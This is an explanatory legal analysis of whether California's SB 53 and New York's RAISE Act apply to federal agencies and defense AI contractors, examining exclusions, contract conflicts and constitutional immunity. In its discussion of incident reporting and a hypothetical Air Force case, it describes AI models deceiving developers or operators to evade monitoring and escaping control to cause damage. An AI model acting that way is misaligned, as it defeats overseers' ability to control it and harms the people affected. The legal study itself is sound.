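# Do California's and New York's frontier AI laws reach federal agencies and defense contractors?

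## The two state laws, the defense work in question, and the order of the legal questions

California and New York have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. Congress has passed no equivalent. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of the amended wording comes from California's act, as the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026),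 shows.

Several companies that must comply with these laws also do defense work. They develop, adapt, supply or run AI models for the US military, the intelligence agencies or the nuclear weapons laboratories. States have little power over the federal government and only limited power over companies when they work for it. A duty that applies to a company's ordinary business may therefore apply only partly, or not at all, to its defense work. How far it applies depends first on the wording of the two acts and then on the US Constitution.

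### What the two laws require

Both states' laws use the same two thresholds to determine whom they cover, one for computing power and one for revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the California act, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of uses. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

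The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so adapting a model for military use adds to the count. If a company spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a model and another 10^23 on adapting it for an Army network, the total is 3.001 × 10^26 and the Army's version is a frontier model, even though the adaptation alone is only a thousandth of the threshold. The result is less clear if a different firm adapts the model. Whether a person is a frontier developer depends on the computing power that person has used or intends to use, which suggests that a contractor adding 10^23 operations to another company's model does not become one. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law now covers them.

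The central duty applies only to large frontier developers, each of which must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

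Both acts define catastrophic risk in the same words. The term covers any foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute in a material way to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

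- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes certain risks, including those from lawful federal government activity. Even without these exclusions, much of what people fear from military AI would fall outside the definition. For example, if a model misidentifies a target and an officer approves a strike that kills a dozen people, the harm is below the threshold and a human was in charge.

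Neither act sets a safety standard that a model must meet. New York's first version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit, but the legislature removed both provisions. A state can instead enforce the company's own written commitment and its duties to publish and report. So apart from a New York requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, nothing in either law stops a company from selling any model to the Army. The laws therefore intrude on federal business much less than a ban or a licensing test would.

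The other duties apply when particular events occur. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, a frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. To deploy means to make the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The definition does not require that the model be available to the public, so delivering it to a single customer under a confidential contract fits the wording.

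Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which both acts divide into four kinds. The first is unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is losing control of a model, when this causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

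Only the deception category requires no actual harm. If a foreign spy service copied a model's weights but did not use them, the theft alone would not trigger a report to either state. This is probably the incident that matters most to the Pentagon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require companies with defense AI deals of $100 million or more to report such thefts to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Both state acts allow for federal rules of this kind. Each state's agency may designate a federal reporting rule if it aims at catastrophic risk and is substantially equivalent to the state's own rule or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule also satisfies the state's incident reporting duty, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

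Finally, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. These prohibitions don't apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith. The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines, recipients and fines.

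| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it |
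| Deadline where death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
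| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No; the 2026 amendments removed it |

In both states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish its basic report and disclose incidents, but these provisions impose no fine if it doesn't. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) presents the tiers as a way to concentrate the burden on the most powerful companies, which is reasonable enough for consumer products. But a well-funded defense start-up with little revenue could stay exempt from the penalties for some time. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a subsidiary of a large group could not avoid them this way.

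Both acts also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from the states' public records laws. A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A company with classified customers can therefore redact a passage and still publish the document.

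### Who supplies frontier AI to the military

The Pentagon buys most of its frontier AI from the companies that lead the commercial market. In July 2025 it signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records from these deals, records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting."

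In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models for everyday use to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

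Classified work runs under separate agreements. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the War Department (the name the Defense Department has used since a 2025 executive order), lists eight suppliers for the department's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI. Reflection had not released any model to the public by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to complain that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond a standard of "lawful operational use." The state laws apply to whoever trained the model, so supplying chips, cloud hosting or software does not by itself bring a company under them. The same is true of supplying software for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence.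 Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the software company Palantir built Maven and that the Pentagon's AI office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, is in charge of it. Maven's users consult models that include OpenAI's and xAI's.

Anthropic is missing from the May list because of a dispute over contract terms. The company wanted to bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes, and it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a senior official's statement that about 90 percent of the military's classified systems had moved to other suppliers by September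 10.

A federal district judge ruled against the government in August, but on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The August ruling remained in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case. The outcome will not change Anthropic's duties under SB 53, which apply because it trains frontier models, regardless of who its customers are.

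### Four kinds of defense work

"Defense AI" is too broad a label for legal purposes because it covers four kinds of work, which differ in who trains the model, who receives it and whether a public version exists.

In a commercial sale, an agency buys the same model the company sells to everyone else, perhaps on more secure servers. Gemini on GenAI.mil seems to be the closest example, though Google sells it there as a government product. The company has to maintain its framework and publish a transparency report for the model's public launch anyway, so the sale to the Pentagon adds little to what a state can require of it.

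A modified version is a public model that the company has adapted for government networks only. ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's product on GenAI.mil, may or may not be one. The Pentagon's announcement describes a familiar commercial experience "tailored to warfighter needs," which could mean a changed model or just different software around the same model. The difference matters legally because a modified version requires a new transparency report only if it is *substantially* modified. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

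A clearer example is a contract document, reported by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, in which the Pentagon sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says that it turned down the request, that the document was a draft, and that the signed contract lacks the clause. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement within hours. Whichever account is right, the request shows that an agency might want a model modified to change behavior that the company's safety measures rely on.

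A contract-only model is one that a company trains solely for an agency. It has no public version, so there is no earlier transparency report to rely on, and the state would be asking for documents about a system that exists only because the federal government ordered it. Redactions in the 2025 contract records make it hard to tell whether any of the prototypes were contract-only.

A government-trained model is one that an agency or a national laboratory trains itself, for instance on a weapons laboratory's own supercomputer. To regulate such a model, the state would have to make demands of a federal body or of whoever runs the laboratory for the federal government.

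A single project can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, a laboratory might take a company's finished model and train it further on classified data. The laboratory has then made a model of its own, separate from the one the company sold, so it makes sense to consider each step separately.

### The Supremacy Clause and the order of the questions

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to them even when state law conflicts with them. In *Within Bounds*, a survey of state power over federal contractors, Rubenstein (2026) identifies three ways the clause limits the states.

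- Preemption: a federal statute, or a regulation made under one, displaces state law that conflicts with it.
- Intergovernmental immunity: a state may not regulate the federal government directly, and may not discriminate against it or against those who deal with it.
- Contractor defenses: under rules that courts have developed, a firm can escape liability under state law for conduct that the federal government directed or authorized.

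Rubenstein argues that these limits leave the states a good deal of room, and that a federal contract does not by itself exempt a firm from ordinary state law. This is a fair starting point for AI companies too, but most of the supporting examples concern detention centers, wages and licensing, where the same rule binds thousands of firms that have no federal business. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only a handful of companies, many of them military suppliers, so the precedents may not all apply.

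The text of the statutes still comes first. If an act does not cover a piece of work, there is no state duty for federal law to displace, and courts generally avoid constitutional rulings when a statute's wording can decide the case. California's legislature also wrote some of the federal limits into section 5 of SB 53, under which the act gives way to preemptive federal law and to federal contracts with which it strictly conflicts. A company may therefore win on state-law grounds alone.

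Both acts are severable, too, so that a court can strike out one application and leave the rest standing. It makes little sense to ask whether "SB 53 applies to the Pentagon." The useful question is whether a particular duty applies to a particular company for a particular model, and a lawyer would work through it in roughly this order:

1. Does the text of the act cover the developer, the model and the activity, or does one of its exclusions apply?
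2. If it does cover them, would enforcing the duty mean regulating the federal government itself? This is most likely with government-trained models.
3. If the duty falls on a private contractor, does the law regulate that contractor in a way the Constitution forbids, or single it out because of its federal customer?
4. Does something specific to the work, such as a contract term, a procurement rule, secrecy law or a defense production order, displace the duty?
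5. Has Congress or the President displaced the state laws as a whole, for defense and civilian work alike?
6. If the duty survives, how would a state enforce it in court, and what defenses could the contractor raise?
7. Once the answers are in for all four kinds of work, how much frontier development could the two laws fail to reach? This last one calls for an estimate, and the secrecy of the contracts makes it a rough one.

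## What each statute excludes by its own words

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has a general exemption for the military or its suppliers. Each has narrower limits in its definitions and closing provisions, and some of these exclude parts of defense work before any constitutional question arises. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent" that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract (section 5(d), the contract-conflict clause) or that federal law preempts it (section 5(e)). The RAISE Act has neither clause, but its definition of "person" excludes government bodies. Both acts also exclude risks from lawful federal activity.

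### Government agencies as "persons"

Under both acts, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, so an agency that trains its own model has duties only if it counts as a person. The New York State Senate's text lists individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert." The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. An Army research center that trains a model above the threshold therefore has no duties under New York's act.

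It is less clear whether the statutes cover private firms that run government facilities. Contractors run nearly all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and several of those contractors are limited liability companies, which New York's list names. If such a firm trains a frontier model for the department, the text seems to cover the firm even though it does not cover the department. The firm could fairly argue that the department is the developer because it did the training and merely used a contractor's staff, but the definition of "person" does not support that argument.

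SB 53 does not define "person," although California's earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the earlier definition matched New York's present wording exactly. Someone who wanted SB 53 to reach public bodies could argue that the legislature dropped the definition on purpose.

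California's courts would probably reject that argument for a federal agency. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state supreme court held that public school districts were not "persons" whom a plaintiff could sue under the California False Claims Act. It relied partly on a traditional rule that general words in a statute do not cover government agencies unless the legislature says so. Courts apply that rule only where covering the agency would infringe sovereign powers, and telling a military agency what to publish about its own models would surely do that.

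Other parts of SB 53 support the same reading. The contract-conflict clause refers to a contract between "a federal government entity" and "a frontier developer," as though these were always different parties. The threshold for a large developer is gross revenue, which suits a company much better than an agency funded by appropriations. So the two acts very likely treat government-trained models the same way, although New York's act is explicit and California's requires some inference.

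New York's RAISE Act also has a geographic limit, applying only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes the act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The text is broader, because training or running a model in the state is enough. But if a company trains a contract-only model in Texas and an agency runs it in Virginia, the act does not cover that model, however much civilian business the company does in New York. California's SB 53 has no matching clause, though courts usually presume that a state legislature does not mean to regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside the state.

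The RAISE Act's "Exceptions" section exempts New York's own AI research consortium and academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, but does not mention defense.

### Risks from "lawful activity of the federal government"

This exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it removes a kind of risk from the law, not a developer, model or customer. Selling to the Navy does not exempt a company from publishing its framework, but the company can leave risks from the Navy's lawful operations out of it.

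California's legislators added the exclusion late. *SB 53* (2025), a September 11 staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but does not describe the cases it was meant for.

Without the exclusion, a supplier might have to treat its customer's ordinary work as a catastrophic risk and explain publicly how it planned to reduce that risk. For example, a model that helps a weapons laboratory design a warhead is giving expert-level assistance in creating a nuclear weapon, and a model that carries out an authorized operation against an enemy's network without supervision is carrying out a cyberattack.

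The exclusion covers the government's use of a model, but the law still applies to the model's abilities. If a company trains a model solely for a contract with a government laboratory, and the model is very good at weapons design, the laboratory's lawful use of it does not count as a catastrophic risk. The chance that thieves will copy the weights from the company's servers and use them to build a weapon still counts, and the company's framework should address it.

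It is much harder to tell whether the exclusion applies when a model escapes control during a lawful operation. Suppose the Air Force uses a frontier model to defend its networks, and the model evades its operators, spreads into civilian hospitals' systems and does $2 billion of damage. The company could argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity, because the damage wouldn't have happened without the operation. The exclusion doesn't require that federal activity be the only source of the risk. Legislators may also have wanted to keep state officials away from military operations, and any report on the incident would have to describe one.

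The better reading is probably that the risk came from the model. The definition lists evading the control of a developer or *user* as a separate danger. If the user is the Air Force, a model that has evaded its control is no longer carrying out the Air Force's activity. The company's reading would remove this category whenever the user was a federal agency. It also fits badly with the neighboring exclusions, which cover information that anyone could find elsewhere and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The model adds little to the danger in those cases, but here its failure is the danger. Finally, AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes findings that name loss of control as a concern, and section 5(b) instructs that the act be construed liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's act has no such instruction.

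Reading the exclusion not to cover escaped models also makes the lawfulness of the underlying military operation irrelevant. Otherwise, a state court would have to decide whether the operation was lawful, a question judges generally try hard to avoid. New York can also settle the matter without a court. As DWT points out, the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, while California's act gives no comparable power to the agency in charge there.

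Developers must report some incidents under any reading of the exclusion, because the categories for loss of control and for theft of or tampering with model weights depend on death or injury, not on catastrophic risk. If a model gets out of control in a lawful exercise and kills one soldier, the developer must report the incident to both states (assuming, for New York, that the model has some connection with the state), even though it is far too small to be a catastrophic risk.

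The reporting duty has two other gaps in military settings. First, the deception category covers only deception of the *developer*, so it would not cover a model that deceives Army operators while running on the Army's own classified network. Second, both states' deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, and a company that cannot see how an agency uses its model may never find out.

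### Delivery to an agency as deployment

The duty to publish a transparency report depends on deployment, which means making the model available to a "third party." The natural meaning of that term is anyone outside the developer, including an agency. A company might argue that an agency is not a third party because it is the company's contractual partner. That argument is weak because both acts also use "third parties" for outside evaluators, who work under agreements with the company too. A company might also argue that New York's definition of "person" excludes agencies, which is also weak because the definition of deployment uses "party" where the drafters could have written "person."

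The exception for deliveries whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model is more useful to a defense supplier. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were prototype contracts, and a prototype that an agency receives mainly for testing does not count as a deployed model. Once soldiers rely on it for daily work, the primary purpose has changed and the report is due. But neither act limits how long an evaluation may last, and the agency and the company are best placed to say what a pilot program is for.

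The same exception covers some transfers to laboratories. Giving a laboratory a model's weights so that it can train the model further on classified data makes the model available for modification, which would normally count as deployment. But the purpose of such a transfer is to develop the model, so it doesn't require a report.

While an agency is testing a contract-only model, two of the acts' duties may not cover it. The model is not deployed, so the company owes no transparency report. Testing by an outside customer isn't the company's internal use, so it would not appear in the summaries that large developers send to the states. The framework still applies, because it must cover all of a large developer's frontier models, whether or not the company has released them. The public can therefore read how the company protects its unreleased weights in general, but learns nothing about this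 particular model.

Both acts also leave open whether a company remains responsible after someone else changes its model. A developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups wanted SB 53 to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, but the enacted text has no such exclusion. If an agency retrains a company's model and the result injures someone, the state could argue that the model is still the company's, and the company could argue that it is now the agency's. The company's position seems stronger the more the agency has changed, since the count of computing operations includes modifications to an earlier model only if the developer makes them.

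### What counts as a strict conflict

The preemption clause in section 5(e) of SB 53 adds little, because federal law would preempt the act to the same extent without it. New York's act has no such clause and is still subject to preemption. The California clause does let a judge treat preemption as a question about the scope of the state's own statute. It probably does not cover intergovernmental immunity, which courts generally treat as a separate doctrine, but a company can invoke that immunity directly under the Constitution.

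Section 5(d) matters more because a contract is not a federal statute or regulation, and a state law normally applies even when a contract conflicts with it. California has chosen to let the contract prevail. In New York, a company would need a federal statute, a regulation or a constitutional rule that supports the contract term.

The phrase "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" is better read as covering only cases in which the company cannot obey both the act and the contract. A broader reading would cover any state duty that makes the contract harder to perform, for example by taking cleared staff away from the work to write reports. But "strictly" has to add something to "conflicts," and the conflict must be with the contract's terms, not with its general aims or the agency's preferences. The instruction to construe the act liberally also counts against a wide exception.

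Even under the narrow reading, it is unclear whether a company can obey both the statute and a contract that forbids publication without the agency's approval if it has not asked for that approval. The company could cite *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), a federal preemption case about warnings on generic drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that the manufacturers could not comply with both state and federal law because they could not strengthen their labels on their own, even though they could have asked the Food and Drug Administration for help. But a California court interpreting a California statute does not have to follow that reasoning, and the contract itself allows the company to ask for approval. It seems more likely that a court would expect the company to ask, and would find a strict conflict only if the agency refused or failed to answer in time.

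The clause covers only contracts between a federal entity and a frontier developer. Many software companies sell to the government through a reseller or a larger contractor, and the clause does not cover an agreement between two companies, even if that agreement repeats every restriction in the government's contract. A developer selling this way could not rely on section 5(d) and would need a federal-law defense, as it would in New York.

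### One model, three contracts

Suppose a large frontier developer in California trains a model solely for an agency, uses it internally, and then delivers it for operational use. The company also sells other models to the public. Its contract with the agency could take one of three forms. The first has no terms on disclosure. The second requires the agency's approval before the company publishes anything about the work. The third forbids the company to report anything about the work to any state but does not restrict publication. On the narrow reading of "strictly conflicts," SB 53 would apply as follows.

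| Duty under SB 53 | Silent contract | Approval needed for publications | No reports to any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework that covers the model | Applies | Applies, except for any passage the agency refuses to clear | Applies |
| Follow the framework | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of delivery | Applies | Applies, except for what the agency refuses to clear | Applies |
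| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Applies | Applies | Does not apply to this model |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Applies | Applies | Does not apply to this model |
| Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Applies | Applies |

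If the contract is silent, all of the statutory requirements apply. The company may still redact its published documents where national security requires it. This makes a strict conflict less likely under any contract, because a company can usually satisfy both the law and the contract by publishing a redacted report.

The contract's approval requirement covers only publication, so the company must still send confidential filings to California's Office of Emergency Services without waiting for the agency. The transparency report is due before or at delivery, but the agency may take months to clear it. The company could comply with both the act and the approval requirement by delivering late, unless the contract also fixes a delivery date. In that case, the act strictly conflicts with the contract, and its deadline does not apply to the uncleared material. It is harder to justify withholding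 the company's website address, contact details and other facts that reveal nothing about the work on this ground.

The ban on state reports removes the two duties to report to the state, but only for the contract model. If the company finds that one of its public models has caused a reportable incident, it must still report it, and its regular summaries to the state must still cover the internal use of its other models. The contract's wording matters because the right to redact applies to documents that a developer *publishes*. Neither act gives an express right to redact the confidential reports, so a contract term that forbids those reports directly conflicts with the duty to file them.

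The 24-hour reporting duty still applies under this contract. The company doesn't have to report to a state authority, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation would often qualify, so the company can comply with both the act and the contract. Normally it would also have to report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, as the legislature's staff noted, but the contract removes that requirement.

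In New York all seven duties would remain under all three contracts, so far as the statute's own words go.

### How the parties can widen the gap

Because of the phrase "to the extent," a contract term displaces individual duties rather than the whole act, as the table shows. But the clause does not limit how many duties the parties can remove this way. Section 5(d) does not require that the term protect national security, be called for by federal law, or predate the duty it displaces, and the agency need not have anything to do with defense. An agency and a company could amend an existing contract to forbid all reports and publications about a model, and most of the disclosure duties for that model would no longer apply.

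The agency and the company might both want section 5(d) of SB 53 to apply, since the agency gets secrecy and the company avoids paperwork and possible penalties. The state loses the information but takes no part in the negotiations. It might not even know, because SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions but not their reliance on section 5(d). However, agencies have their own reasons to want a supplier's risk assessments to exist, and a company that has promised the public full reporting in its framework might mislead people if it quietly stopped.

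The clause can apply to how a model behaves as well as to what its developer discloses. A large developer must follow its own framework, which might include a commitment that its models will refuse certain dangerous requests. If a contract required a version that rarely refuses, as a disputed draft of OpenAI's Pentagon contract did, complying with the contract could violate the framework. Section 5(d) would then suspend the duty to follow the framework to the extent of the conflict. The company could get a similar result by writing an exception for government versions into the framework, but it would have to publish that change and its reasons.

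SB 53's whistleblower protections forbid a frontier developer to enter into a contract that stops employees responsible for critical safety risks from reporting certain dangers or violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. But the act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. These rules become circular if a federal contract contains such a restriction, because signing it breaks the act but also creates the conflict that would exempt the company. The sensible reading is that the ban on entering into the contract applies in full, because until the company signs, there is no contract for the act to conflict with, and otherwise a company could escape the ban by breaking it. The company has a better argument against the act's ban on *enforcing* such a term, because by then the contract exists.

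### Where the contract clause came from

The clause is a shortened version of one in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, undergo yearly audits and withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk. Legislators added the original clause during the summer of 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, prints a draft without it, but the version that reached the governor includes it.

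The two clauses differ in two ways that matter for defense work. SB 53's exception applies to the whole act, while SB 1047's applied only to the section containing the main safety duties, so a contract could not have displaced that bill's whistleblower protections. SB 53 also lacks an equivalent of SB 1047's second sentence, which would have kept the safety duties in force for any use "not the subject of a contract with a federal government entity," even if a federal agency had already developed, trained or used the model.

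The missing sentence could matter if a company adapted a military model for public release and its federal contract forbade it to publish risk assessments of any version of the model. Under SB 1047, the public release would have remained fully covered. Under SB 53, the company could argue that the duty to publish risk summaries strictly conflicts with the contract for the civilian version too. The state could answer that the clause should not let a contract for one product govern another. That reading is sensible, but it is not written into section 5(d).

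The legislative record does little to explain either clause. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, covers that month's amendments, from penalties to open-source models, but does not mention federal contracts. Neither the committee analysis of SB 53 nor the official digest of the enacted version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), discusses the contract clause. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 is slightly more helpful. He rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, which makes it hard to claim that state policy was to leave the whole subject to the federal government.

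Colorado's 2024 AI act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring and lending, excluded some federal contract work more bluntly. Its duties did not apply to a company's work under, or in connection with, a contract with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, unless the system played a substantial part in decisions about employment or housing. Colorado's legislature later postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026. The 2024 wording is included here as an example of drafting, and Colorado law may have changed since.

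Under a clause like that, the company in the example above would have no state-law duties for its model if its customer were the Pentagon, because having any of the three contracts would be enough to exempt it. The clause would not exempt the company if its customer were the Central Intelligence Agency or the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. California's clause covers contracts with any federal agency, but the company has to identify a contract term that it would break by obeying the state law.

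## Would the state be regulating the federal government itself?

A state may not regulate the federal government directly unless Congress has clearly allowed it to. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act seems to count a federal agency as a "person", so an agency that trains its own model is apparently exempt even without this rule. But the rule also means that a state could not bind agencies by changing the definition, for example by amending SB 53 to name the Army as a frontier developer. The rule matters more at the national laboratories, because the wording of the acts may well cover the private firms that run them.

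### The ban on direct regulation

The rule comes from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Maryland's tax on the Second Bank of the United States. Congress had chartered the bank in 1816, Maryland taxed it two years later, and James McCulloch, the cashier of the Baltimore branch, refused to pay. The Court said that states have no power to "retard, impede, burthen, or in any manner control" the laws that Congress passes to carry out federal powers. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that federal law could not be supreme if each state could put obstacles in its way. The amount of the tax made no difference. But the ruling did not extend to a tax on the bank's real estate that other property owners in the state also paid.

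A century later, in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a safety law. Maryland had arrested and fined a Post Office employee for driving a government mail truck to Washington without a state license, which required an examination and a three-dollar fee. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state could not make a federal employee stop work until a state officer found him competent, because judging competence was the Post Office's job. Holmes did not exempt federal employees from all state law. He thought a general rule, such as one on how to turn at a street corner, might well apply to a mail driver because it would affect the work only incidentally.

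*Mayo v. United States* (1943) shows that even a minor state requirement can break the rule. Florida required a stamp on every bag of commercial fertilizer to show that the inspection fee had been paid. When the US Department of Agriculture shipped unstamped fertilizer into the state for a soil conservation program, Florida ordered a halt to its distribution. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the inspections protected farmers from fraud but held that Florida could not collect the fee, because the United States would have to pay it before carrying out one of its own functions. Florida also argued that the government was merely passing fertilizer from manufacturers to farmers, but the Court disagreed because the government owned the fertilizer. It distinguished earlier cases about suppliers and contractors, who had been acting for themselves.

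For a long time, courts also struck down state laws that only raised the federal government's costs. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Washington* (2022) explains how they stopped doing so. A state law may now make federal work more expensive if it does so indirectly and treats everyone alike. A state still may not regulate the federal government directly, even through a neutral law that imposes only a small burden.

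### Why only Congress can lift the immunity

Congress can consent to state regulation of federal agencies and has often done so for pollution. The Clean Air Act shows how explicit that consent has to be.

Until 1970, Congress only asked federal facilities to cooperate with state air pollution officials, and many did little. That year it amended the Clean Air Act to make them comply with state "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution" to the same extent as any person. Kentucky interpreted this to include its permit system, which barred any source of air pollution from operating without the state's permission. It asked several Army installations, two Tennessee Valley Authority power plants and a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah to apply for permits. The federal officials refused, although they supplied or offered the data required for the application, and Kentucky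 sued.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hancock v. Train* (1976), a state may regulate a federal activity only where there is "a clear congressional mandate," and only as far as that mandate goes. The Court ruled 7–2 that federal facilities in Kentucky had to meet the state's emission limits and compliance timetables but did not need its permits. The Clean Air Act did not define "requirements," and Congress had not said that federal facilities must comply with *all* state requirements.

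The Court derived this from two principles. The first is that the Supremacy Clause leaves federal functions free of state control unless Congress decides otherwise. The second is an old rule of interpretation that general words in a statute do not take away the government's own rights. Together they mean the federal government wins whenever the statute is unclear. Kentucky's reading was sensible, and the Court did not deny that states would find it harder to run their programs without permits, but neither point could substitute for clear language in the statute.

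The Clean Air Act, the statute at issue in *Hancock*, also had a clause preserving the states' general power to adopt their own pollution rules. The U.S. Supreme Court said such a clause might show that Congress had not displaced state law, but it did not subject federal facilities to that law. So if Congress passed an AI statute that simply left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place, federal agencies would remain immune from both.

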